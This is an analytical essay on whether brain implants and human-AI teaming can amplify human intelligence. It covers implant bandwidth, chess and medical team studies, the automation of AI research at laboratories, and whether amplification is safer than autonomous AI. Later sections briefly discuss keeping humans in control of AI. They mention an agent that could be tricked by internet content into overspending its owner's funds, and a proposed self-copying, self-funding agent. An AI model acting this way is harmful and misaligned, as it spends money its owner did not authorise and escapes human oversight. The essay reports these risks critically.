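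Matt Angle has an interest in the answer because he runs Paradromics, which makes implants, but he is right that a slow stream of decisions can require a fast recording. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the plate contains only a few characters. Likewise, an implant may need thousands of electrodes to work out which word someone is trying to say. Zheng and Meister's estimate shows that ten times as many electrodes won't let a person say ten times as much, but it is not an argument against better electrodes for patients.

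A more promising idea is for an implant to use signals its owner never deliberately sends. Jiang explains that a good enough recording might show where the owner's attention is, which words she is considering, and whether she has just noticed a mistake. An agent could then explain a difficult paragraph as soon as she became confused, without waiting for a question. This could get around the limit on what she can express, but not the limit on how fast she can understand the explanation. Eye-tracking cameras could provide some of the same information without an implant.

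Many of the signals a brain implant picks up are not things the user means to say. A word may become active in the user's brain because they are considering it, reading it or trying not to say it. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, and got up to 74 per cent of the words right. In some tests, the system also picked up numbers that participants were silently counting. The researchers showed that the system could stay off until a participant imagined a password. Jiang argues that people will have to confirm what an implant sends on their behalf, which takes time.

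Speed could also help by changing habits. As Rhodes's experiment suggested, people might consult an agent far more often if they only had to think of a question. This is a good reason to make requests easier, but the benefit would come more from shortening the delay before each request than from sending more bits. Even a link that carries very few bits per second could remove most of that delay.

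A person also doesn't need a fast link to control a powerful machine, as Ashby's plumber example suggests. A scientist who picks one of 1,000 research plans transmits only about 10 bits, even if her agent then works for a month. A slow link therefore need not leave the AI outside human control, as Musk fears it must. The scientist's control depends more on whether she understands the plans well enough to choose between them than on the speed of the link.

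### Would a bigger brain avoid the limit?

Kurzweil could reply that all of this concerns the brain people have now, and that if its circuits set the limit, adding new ones might raise it. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya agrees that architecture matters more than channels, writing that "A bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." Bonobos and humans have similar eyes, ears and hands, and the essay attributes their difference in ability to how their brains are built.

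The bonobo shows that good input and output are not enough for human intelligence, but they may still matter, because humans use language to exchange far more information with one another than bonobos do. Language, however, depends on brain circuits that bonobos lack, which supports the essay's main point. Its author thinks that real augmentation would require an artificial structure, with circuits like the brain's, that developed alongside the brain. Vinge's proposal about embryos rests on a similar idea.

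In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that sending more data into the brain would do little to speed up thinking unless engineers also upgraded the circuits that make sense of the data. Since those circuits include almost all of the brain, engineers would need to build a replacement for the whole brain, and anyone who could do that could build human-level AI. That AI would work just as well outside the body, so surgery would be unnecessary.

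This is a strong objection to the final stage of Kurzweil's plan, but an earlier stage could still work. Engineers might learn to imitate some parts of the brain before others, and for a while a hybrid could do things that neither a person nor a machine could do alone. That period would have to begin before AI surpassed people in most fields, but implants are developing much more slowly than AI.

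### Why not keep the device outside the skull?

Bostrom's better-known objection is that healthy people can get most of the benefits of an implant from devices outside their bodies, with far less risk and expense. They can already use the internet with their eyes and fingers. Implanting electrodes can cause bleeding and infection, and the electrodes may move. In one study that Bostrom cites, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. A patient may reasonably accept such risks to relieve a severe disability, but a healthy person would want a very large gain in return, and there is little sign that implants would provide it.

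Surgery will probably become safer, and treating patients will probably pay for the research, as supporters can point out. Some therapies may gradually turn into enhancements. But even a safe implant has to offer a benefit, and external devices keep improving too. When Bostrom wrote, speech recognition was clumsy and no agent could carry out a complicated request. Both now work well, which makes it harder for an implant to offer an advantage.

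Urban makes a similar point by accident in his essay. In a line reproduced on organism.earth's *Tim Urban* page, he wrote that being a cyborg comes from a person's capabilities, "not from which side of the skull those capabilities are generated". By that reasoning, people don't need to implant the computer.

### What implants can do now

Today's implants help people who have lost the use of their muscles. To restore speech, a surgeon places electrodes in the part of the brain that controls the lips, tongue and jaw. When the patient tries to speak, the electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons. Several times a second, software estimates which speech sounds the patient is attempting, and a language model then finds the most likely words. It can select "I need some water" over "I knead sum water", which sounds the same, because the first is a more likely sequence of words.

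In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues used this method to decode the speech of a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually causes paralysis. She reached 62 words a minute, or about 6 bits a second, but the system got 24 per cent of her words wrong when using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reduced the error rate to 2.5 per cent for a man with the same disease. He has since used his implant at home for thousands of hours, averaging about 56 words a minute.

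This is an enormous improvement for a man whose speech other people can hardly understand. But it is only a little over a third of the speed of ordinary speech, so a healthy person who used the implant instead of speaking would lose most of her bandwidth. Implants that convey words are all much slower than even Vinge's crude link of 100 bits a second, which he considered slow.

Faster responses can also mean more errors. In 2025 Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues turned the same man's brain signals directly into sound in about a fortieth of a second, which let him change his intonation and sing simple melodies. But the system had no language model to correct its output, and listeners understood only about 60 per cent of his words.

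In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had used his brain implant to control a computer cursor and reached 8 bits a second in a game of clicking squares on a grid, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click counts for nearly 10 bits, so a score of 8 means about 49 correct clicks a minute. The score measures how well he can point. Most clicks on a real screen are choices between far fewer options and convey fewer bits, so he doesn't necessarily communicate twice as fast as a typist at 4 bits a second.

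Arbaugh set this record after about 85 per cent of the implant's threads, which carry its electrodes, had slipped out of place. His scores fell at first, but Neuralink's engineers more than made up the loss by improving the software. So the number of working electrodes is a poor guide to what a person can do with them.

Headsets avoid surgery but get a much weaker signal. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 study, tested a headband that picks up electrical signals at the forehead. Users reached only 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second with it, compared with about 5 to 6 with a mouse, even though some of the signals it uses come from muscles and eye movements rather than the brain.

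### How far have the trials got?

Few people have these devices. A 2024 review by Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 participants in all trials of implanted interfaces up to the end of 2023. Neuralink alone has now worked with more than 30 people. On 25 November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that companies use to seek permission to sell a device. The trial, LINK, will involve people with ALS (Dent (2026), in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*).

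The FDA has approved the trial but not the implant. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink's announcement did not include the number of participants or the length of the trial. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page also lists active trials for controlling a computer or robotic arm and for restoring speech. A trial for people with severe vision loss has not begun.

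Musk told Urban in 2017 that healthy people might be able to use such implants in 8 to 10 years, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked for patients. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It* said at the time that this would not happen. The sceptical forecast looks right, since the ten years end in 2027 and all of Neuralink's listed trials are for people with severe disabilities.

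### Can an implant improve memory?

A memory implant would address the limit inside the brain more directly than a faster cursor. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tested one on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate their seizures. Each patient looked at pictures and later tried to pick them out from others. The researchers recorded how activity in one part of the hippocampus led to activity in the next when the patient remembered correctly, and used the recordings to build a mathematical model for each patient. In later trials, the model predicted the pattern that should accompany a successful memory, and the electrodes delivered it.

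Memory improved by about 35 per cent in relative terms, so a patient who would otherwise have recognised 50 pictures out of 100 would recognise about 68 with the implant. The experiment had only a handful of patients. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the result doesn't show that the implant would help a healthy brain, which may already produce the right pattern most of the time.

Later results have been less consistent. In 2024 Brent Roeder, Hampson and colleagues tried to help 14 epilepsy patients remember pictures of particular kinds of things, such as animals or tools. Stimulation noticeably changed memory in about 22 per cent of cases, sometimes for the worse. Changes were more common in people with poor memory who were stimulated on both sides of the brain. Another team, led by Youssef Ezzyat and Michael Kahana, stimulated a different region only when their software predicted that the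 patient was about to forget a word. In 25 patients, this raised recall by about 15 per cent.

Even the best of these results is far from superintelligence, and mnemonics can improve recall much more for some kinds of data. A phone can also store every picture its owner has ever taken. An implant might be better because its owner would remember the pictures herself and could think about them along with everything else she knows. Nobody has yet tested whether such implants make patients better at reasoning.

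Restoring an ability is also easier than raising it above the normal level, because an implant that restores speech can use circuits the patient trained over a lifetime of talking. An implant that gave someone a new ability would have to supply the circuits or wait for the brain to develop them. Similarly, the fact that a hearing aid can restore normal hearing is no reason to expect that turning up the volume will let the wearer follow ten conversations at once.

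### New companies and their plans

Several companies hope to reach healthy customers by avoiding electrodes in brain tissue. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which takes its name from the idea in his essay. In August 2025, before the company had fully launched, the Financial Times reported that it was valued at $850 million, according to The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*. OpenAI became its lead investor on 15 January 2026. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) criticises Altman for presenting a commercial project as a prophecy. It is reasonable to be wary of people who say we must merge with machines when they also own the companies that would sell us the connection, though their financial interest doesn't make them wrong.

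Merge Labs plans to connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, and to carry the signals with ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain. Subsense, a Californian start-up, plans to send nanoparticles through the nose into the brain, where they would read and stimulate neurons. Neither company has shown that a person can communicate using its method.

Neuralink is also considering alternatives to its threads. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons that technicians would grow outside the body and lay on the surface of the brain. The neurons would grow into the brain, and a device would read them with a camera or electrodes and send signals back with light. This is closer to Vinge's picture of a brain and an interface growing together, but a patent doesn't show that an invention works in people.

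Conduit, another start-up, is working on a headset that turns thoughts into text. It has recorded about 10,000 hours of brain signals from thousands of people as they talked or typed, and is training AI models to work out what they were about to say. In its published examples, the models' output captures the general meaning of some sentences but not the exact words.

In 2025 scientists at Meta used brain activity recorded outside the skull to decode sentences that 35 healthy volunteers were typing. They got 32 per cent of the characters wrong on average with a scanner that weighs about half a tonne, and 67 per cent wrong with electrodes on the scalp. More data and better models will probably reduce these errors. A headset as accurate as today's best implants would help people who can't speak, and anyone who wants to send a private message on a crowded train. But it would give healthy people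 more bandwidth only if it carried more than the 15 bits a second they can already send by speaking into a microphone.

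## Do people working with AI outdo AI alone, and for how long?

A faster link to an AI helps only while the person has something useful to contribute. If the AI would do just as well without her, she isn't part of a superintelligence, though she may own one. To test whether she adds anything, researchers have to compare the pair with the AI alone, but many studies compare the pair only with the person alone.

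### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and machines competing both separately and together. In 1993, when programs could already beat almost everyone, Vinge proposed chess teams that combined a person and a computer. He wondered how a person might use the program's power "to get something even better".

In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played six games in Spain against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a chess program. Kasparov called this advanced chess. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers, but the match with them ended 3–3. Kasparov said the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating. The match showed that computers can make two players more equal, but it did not test whether either man played better with a program than the program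 would have played alone.

A 2005 tournament on the website Playchess did test this by letting anyone enter with any mixture of people and computers, a format known as freestyle. Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, went out early. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers, who beat teams that included grandmasters. They knew which program to trust in which kind of position, and when to make it look deeper. In Ashby's terms, the amateurs selected among programs, which did nearly all the selecting among moves. Kasparov concluded that a weak player who used a computer well could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player who used a computer badly.

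The advantage mixed teams had in 2005 seems to have been temporary. This result is good evidence about that year, but people often cite it as evidence that humans and machines will remain partners. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written admiringly about freestyle chess, thought a turning point might be near. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle event, mixed teams won 53 games and unaided programs won 42, though these totals don't account for how many of each took part. Programs have become far stronger since then.

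The best chess programs now have ratings of about 3,600, compared with about 2,850 for the best people. Under the chess rating system, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game. A gap of 750 points gives 0.013, or about one point in 76 games. This estimate is rough because people and programs are rated in separate competitions, but it suggests that a champion's own choice of move would seldom improve on the program's.

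Correspondence chess gives people their best remaining chance to improve on a chess program's play, because they have days for each move and the international federation lets them use programs. Players in recent world championship finals have drawn nearly all their games. These draws don't prove that people add nothing, because when both sides defend almost perfectly, a player who finds slightly better moves than his program still only draws. A fairer test would match a player and program against the same program alone, with equal computing time, starting from positions that are hard to defend.

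A person can help a machine that is better than him overall. Suppose a player disagrees with his program about ten moves and is right about three. Overruling it every time makes the play worse, but he can improve the play if he can tell which three he is right about. Cramton and Stephen had this kind of judgement about their programs. Such judgement kept mixed teams ahead of programs alone for at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory, and perhaps for seventeen.

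### Better than the person, or better than both?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looks for the same pattern outside chess. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 effect sizes, which express the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that researchers can compare very different tasks.

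People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74 per cent of people without it. But the teams did worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, so the average team would beat about 41 per cent of the better partner's scores. The typical team fell between its two members, so Martech Zone, a marketing site, was wrong to report that teams did worse "than either working alone".

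Two of the experiments show how this happens. In one, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. The people were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI. In the other, which involved identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. These people knew enough about birds to take the AI's advice selectively.

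Across the whole collection, too, people working with AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. MIT Sloan also reports that combinations worked better for creating content, but only about a tenth of the results concerned such tasks.

These experiments are now mostly of historical interest as a measure of AI's abilities, since many used simple systems that gave an answer but couldn't discuss it. The link between the relative skill of person and AI and the value of teaming them should last longer, because it depends on whether people can recognise the AI's mistakes. This link also gives supporters of amplification a reason to worry, since every improvement in AI moves some tasks from those where people improve the result to those where they make it worse.

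### Medicine, forecasting and programming

In 2025 Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google published a test in which 20 doctors listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each of 302 difficult cases. The list included the correct diagnosis 34 per cent of the time when doctors worked without help, 44 per cent when they could search the internet and other sources, and 52 per cent when they could use a medical language model. The model alone scored 59 per cent, higher than the doctors who could use it.

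The gap between a model alone and a person using it can be even wider for patients. In a study first released in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. The language models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenario. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever sources they normally would. Many left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's answer.

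Doctors add more when they answer independently and researchers then combine their answers with the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different errors.

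To see why this helps, and why it may stop helping, suppose two doctors and a machine vote on a yes-or-no diagnosis. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 89.6 per cent of the time. If the machine improves to 90 per cent, the majority rises to 92.8 per cent, so the doctors still help. But if the machine reaches 95 per cent, the majority is right only 94.4 per cent of the time, and the machine does better alone. The break-even point is about 94 per cent. Above it, the doctors can help only if they know when they are likely to be right, as good freestyle players did. All three medical studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may be past this point for some written cases, though not necessarily for examining patients in person.

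There is less evidence about human-AI teams in forecasting. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that people who could consult a language model designed to help with forecasting were 23 per cent more accurate than people who had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. This shows that the AI helped people, but not that the teams outdid the AI alone. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, still beat every model it had tested. It projected from its trend line that models would catch up in late 2026.

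Trials of AI in programming have had conflicting results. In 2023 Sida Peng and colleagues reported that programmers finished a set task faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster.

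METR's February 2026 follow-up estimated that AI now cut task times by 18 per cent for developers from its 2025 trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Neither figure clearly differed from zero, but METR thought both were too low because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld from the study the tasks where it would have helped most.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by letting everyone use AI and varying the model. In this November pilot, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that adapts a language model to a new purpose. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. This could be read as amplification, because each hour of human work achieved 1.8 times as much, or as automation, because the same work needed 45 per cent less human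 time. METR would need to run the models with no participants to find out how much the people added.

People probably still add a lot to AI's work in ordinary office research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six current models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress. None of the models met the standard the group expects of its employees.

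### The human share sets a ceiling

Even when a person improves the result, she takes time. Suppose that she must still do a fraction h of a job, measured by how long the job took before AI, and that the machine does the rest s times faster. Then:

total speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. It is also why Licklider could expect to work only six or seven times faster if a machine did all his preparation.

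| Human share (h) | Machine 10 times faster | 100 times | 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 34 | 48 | 50 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |

Suppose our scientist used to need 50 hours to plan a study. She now does 10 of those hours herself, and the machine does the other 40 hours of work in 24 minutes. The job takes 10.4 hours, which is 4.8 times faster, and her part takes up 96 per cent of that time. A machine ten times faster still would save only another 22 minutes. If she cut her own part to one hour and left the rest to the original machine, the job would take about an hour and a half, which is 34 times faster than the original 50 hours.

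Anyone in a hurry will want to reduce the human's part in the work, even if her judgement is excellent, because waiting for her could let a rival finish first. This pressure grows as the AI improves, because her part then takes up a larger share of the total time.

If each plan needs ten hours of her attention, she can finish only four in a 40-hour week, however many agents she runs. AI can speed up her own part, for example by pointing out the three assumptions that matter most. This is a real gain because it lowers h. But if she spends ten minutes on a plan instead of ten hours, it is hard to say whether she is judging it or just approving it.

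### When is human judgement worth the delay?

Suppose the scientist takes two hours to review a plan, and a bad plan wastes 200 hours of work. If 4 per cent of the machine's plans are bad and she catches half of them, a review saves 0.04 × 0.5 × 200 = 4 hours on average, twice the time it takes. If the machine improves until only 1 per cent of its plans are bad, a review saves one hour on average, less than the time it takes. The case for reviewing is weaker still if she sometimes rejects good plans.

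The answer changes if a mistake can't be undone. Two hours of checking is worthwhile even if only one plan in ten thousand would give volunteers a dangerous dose, provided that she can recognise the dangerous plan, since otherwise her review would delay the harm without preventing it.

Human judgement adds little delay, proportionally, when the rest of the work is slow. If a study of memory in old age takes ten years, mostly because the researcher has to wait for people to grow older, a week spent thinking about the plan adds only about 0.2 per cent. A week's delay would matter much more in software development, where a machine might otherwise write and test a new version every hour. So people can reasonably stay involved in building bridges or running long medical trials well after their involvement has begun to slow programming significantly.

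### Who does the research in AI laboratories?

AI development has both conditions that push people out, because it consists largely of software and the companies are racing one another. Three of these companies have recently published figures on how much of the work still needs people.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring the share of AI research and development that AI performs. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

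In November, the second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at tasks that researchers gave to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of these tasks without help in October, twice the share in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents failed at 75 per cent of the tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

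Google DeepMind's figures from October make people look more important. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. If the changes that needed a person took as long as before, finishing the other 12 per cent instantly would speed up coding by only 14 per cent (1 ÷ 0.88 = 1.14). But steering an agent usually takes less time than writing the code, so the actual gain is probably larger.

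These numbers don't show which company has automated the most. Researchers can choose to give an agent only the tasks it is likely to complete, which raises OpenAI's figure. In DeepMind's 88 per cent figure, a change counts as needing a person whether that person rewrote it or typed one sentence. And a project led by Claude may still stop whenever a supervisor asks a question.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September instalment, reported that its research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for each working day of human labour. People intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important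 bottlenecks, as the formula implies.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 programming sessions. People made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so expertise still increased what the person and Claude could do together. This is the best recent evidence for amplification, although experts may also bring clearer tasks.

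The division is less clear among academic scientists. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists usually supplied a specific research question and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. But when they were still looking for a direction, they often asked the AI what to investigate. They followed up on only about a third of its answers, and did so more often when the work needed greater expertise.

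People might expect to keep their advantage in research longest when choosing what to do next. Anthropic tested Claude's choices at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. If "matched" means that Claude's choice was at least as good, researchers still chose better about a third of the time in April. As in chess, the company benefits from keeping them only if they can tell when their own choice is better.

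### How much faster does the whole laboratory get?

In the only close look outsiders have had, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Its estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it analysed the tests. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

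A doubling of the pace is far less than the increase in code or agent time, and researchers disagree about why. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress by making its staff more productive would take about ten times the improvement it had observed, or roughly a fortyfold speed-up in labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a speed-up of about fivefold would be enough. Neither used Amdahl's law, but it shows how much the answer depends on the share of the process that can't be accelerated. A fivefold speed-up doubles the pace if that share is about 38 per cent, while a fortyfold speed-up is needed if it is 49 per cent.

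That fixed part could also be time researchers spend waiting for computers to run their experiments, and OpenAI lists computing power as another limit. If experiments take up most of the remaining time, a company gains little by removing people from decisions, so it is under less pressure to do so than the formula first suggests. A shortage of computers could therefore keep people involved for longer, though it would also slow amplification.

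People still do some of the research at every AI laboratory. METR (2026), summarizing tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model than Fable 5, judged it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. But the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from almost none to a quarter in six months. In chess, the best teams included people for at least eight years, and the equivalent period in AI research may be much shorter.

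### What people contributed to a famous proof

In mathematics, AI can already do the central part of the work alone. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, nearly every point moves but the axis stays where it is, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace. The problem is whether every transformation of a certain well-behaved kind, acting on an infinite-dimensional space, must leave some smaller space in place in this way. Claude's paper gives a transformation that doesn't, so the answer is no.

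The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras recounts in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) how an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. People had built the model and supplied the question, the definitions and decades of partial results, including Per Enflo's counterexample for a different kind of infinite-dimensional space. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument. When a checker verifies the proof, people mainly have to make sure that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant.

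No person improved on the machine's search in this case. Mathematicians now know something new, but anyone who reads the five pages gains as much as the people who ran the model. The result was also unusually easy to check, because a machine can quickly test every step of a proof. No program can confirm a theory of memory loss without data from ageing people. Mathematics probably shows what happens to the human share of the work when checking takes almost no effort, and other sciences will follow more slowly.

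### Can people keep the job of setting aims?

People still decided that the invariant subspace problem was worth solving. This fits David Brin's division of labour, in which people choose the aims. The division is attractive because a machine can become better at reaching goals without showing that its owner wanted the wrong ones.

But setting aims can take very little time. Ashby's designer stated his conditions once and could then leave. If our scientist says "find out why memory fails" and returns a month later for the answer, she has supplied the aim, but few people would call her superintelligent. To contribute more, she has to choose between aims as the work reveals new possibilities, for example by deciding whether to give up some accuracy to get a treatment to patients sooner. If she doesn't understand those possibilities, she can supply only a general wish, and her agent will have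 to work out the rest from what it knows about her.

So the job that people may keep longest can also shrink to almost nothing. In 2010, Vinge didn't expect biology to keep up. He wrote that biological life has its virtues but "doesn't have legs" in this context, meaning that it lacks staying power.

He did offer people a more modest future. Living things depend on one another, and he thought machines might never overcome some of their weaknesses compared with biological life. Even if they did, disasters can happen to any kind of being, so later minds should be glad to have ordinary humans around as "the all-purpose backup". That may be a good reason to keep people alive, but it gives them nothing to do unless those later minds fail.

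## Is amplification safer than building autonomous AI?

Vinge's backup humans would live at the mercy of minds they could not understand. Many supporters of amplification hope to avoid this by making people the first superintelligent minds. If that worked, nobody would have to control a superintelligence from outside.

### The case for amplifying people

An AI system starts with whatever aims its training produces. Making those aims match what people intend, known as alignment, is hard partly because nobody can write down everything people care about. A scientist who extends her mind with tools already cares about the volunteers in her experiments and would reject a plan that endangered them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is sceptical of amplification, but in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) he granted that a kind person starts with all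 the moral complexity that an AI's designers would have to supply.

Amplification could also happen slowly enough for people to follow. Vinge wrote in 2010 that many enthusiasts found it a "safe and comforting path", because people who kept getting smarter might understand the Singularity as well as they had understood earlier technological revolutions. Our scientist could add one tool a year and drop any that made her reckless. She would also take part in what came next. Vinge's most extravagant hope in 1993 was that people would become their own successors, and that knowing where they came from would temper any injustice along the way.

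People can correct a gradual change only if they notice it. The developers in METR's first trial, for example, did not notice that AI had slowed them down. Altman said of the merge that "gradual processes are hard to notice." He admitted becoming extremely addicted to the internet before he made a real effort to resist. In 2025 he still expected a slow merge, according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. A slow merge may be safer than a fast one, but his experience suggests that people could change a great deal before they objected.

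### Musk and Altman on merging

Musk has said in interviews that he hopes an AI closely joined to its owner might serve her as the cortex serves the limbic system. The cortex is capable of much more complex thought, yet much of its activity goes into getting the food and comfort that the limbic system drives us to seek. But evolution, not a fast connection, made the cortex so helpful. Both parts evolved together in one body, and animals whose intelligence didn't keep them alive left few descendants. A language model has no such history with its owner, and the company that makes it can keep running copies for other people after she dies.

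Altman called a merge between people and AI "probably our best-case scenario" because he expected conflict between any two species that both want to dominate the planet. He wanted people and AI to form a single team that all care about one another. But connecting an AI to someone's brain would not make it care about people, and an AI that already cared about everyone's well-being would be safe without a merge. If the person and the AI had different aims, joining them might just move the conflict inside one person.

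### Buterin's argument for feedback at every step

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, has a better argument because he explains how closeness would prevent harm. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he first considers two other plans for superintelligence and finds both unsatisfactory.

Under one plan, a single international body would build superintelligence. Buterin feared that this could lead to permanent tyranny. In all nine polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years for everyone to letting one group monopolize it. The polls were small, and his readers are not typical of the public.

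Under the other plan, many AIs would compete and keep one another in check. People in the Ethereum community try to maintain a similar balance among the programs that run its network. The most popular program's share fell from over 70 to under 45 per cent, but only because people worked to reduce it. Buterin expected the strongest self-improving AI to pull ahead of the others before anyone could restore the balance. He also thought humans would end up as pets even if a balance lasted.

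Buterin therefore preferred tools that keep people involved throughout the work. Most image generators take one request and do the rest. He wanted something more like a drawing program, in which the artist or the AI makes a rough draft and the two revise it together. He would extend this approach to brain interfaces and perhaps, eventually, to uploaded minds. If people give feedback at each step, they have less reason to leave the planning to the AI, so it has fewer chances to do something terrible on its own. This could work even if the AI did not share its owner's values, provided the owner understood each step and could stop it.

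The drawback is that waiting for human approval slows the AI down. Buterin imagined an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, so it would do an hour's worth of human thinking in 3.6 seconds. If its owner took ten seconds to approve each step, the pair would need 13.6 seconds, nearly four times as long as the AI alone. Ten seconds is also very little time to judge an hour's work. If the owner took ten minutes, the pair would need about 168 times as long as the AI alone. Buterin hoped that brain interfaces would cut the time people and AI take to communicate from seconds to milliseconds, but the interfaces would do much less to speed up the owner's judgement.

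In 1993, Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to make a superhuman mind safe would also make it clearly less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. Someone who checks every step of an AI's work faces the same competition from people who don't.

Buterin's later proposals partly address this. In January 2025 he suggested a way to cut the world's computing capacity by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI began to get out of control, as Bitcoinist reported. In February 2026 he criticised a developer's plan for an agent that would earn its own money and copy itself. He warned that as AI grows more powerful, such projects raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome", according to ForkLog.

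Buterin (2026), in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, applies the idea to personal agents. He wants AI to be a "bicycle for the mind" instead of a car whose passenger falls asleep. If an owner gives an agent her private key to buy coffee, something on the internet might trick it into spending much more. He therefore wants agents to do some things alone but ask the owner, or perhaps an independent AI model, before doing others. This is a sensible way to use limited human attention, since most routine purchases such as coffee do not need review.

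### Vinge's doubts about human nature

In 1993 Vinge hoped that some form of amplification would be clearly safer than the other routes to superhuman intelligence. He concluded that amplification might give people more options, but he could not say that it was safe.

Vinge's main worry was that evolution has left people ready to treat competition as a matter of life and death. This is often unnecessary today, because a company that loses to a rival can copy its methods or join it. He thought a mind built from scratch might possibly be far kinder than one "based on fang and talon".

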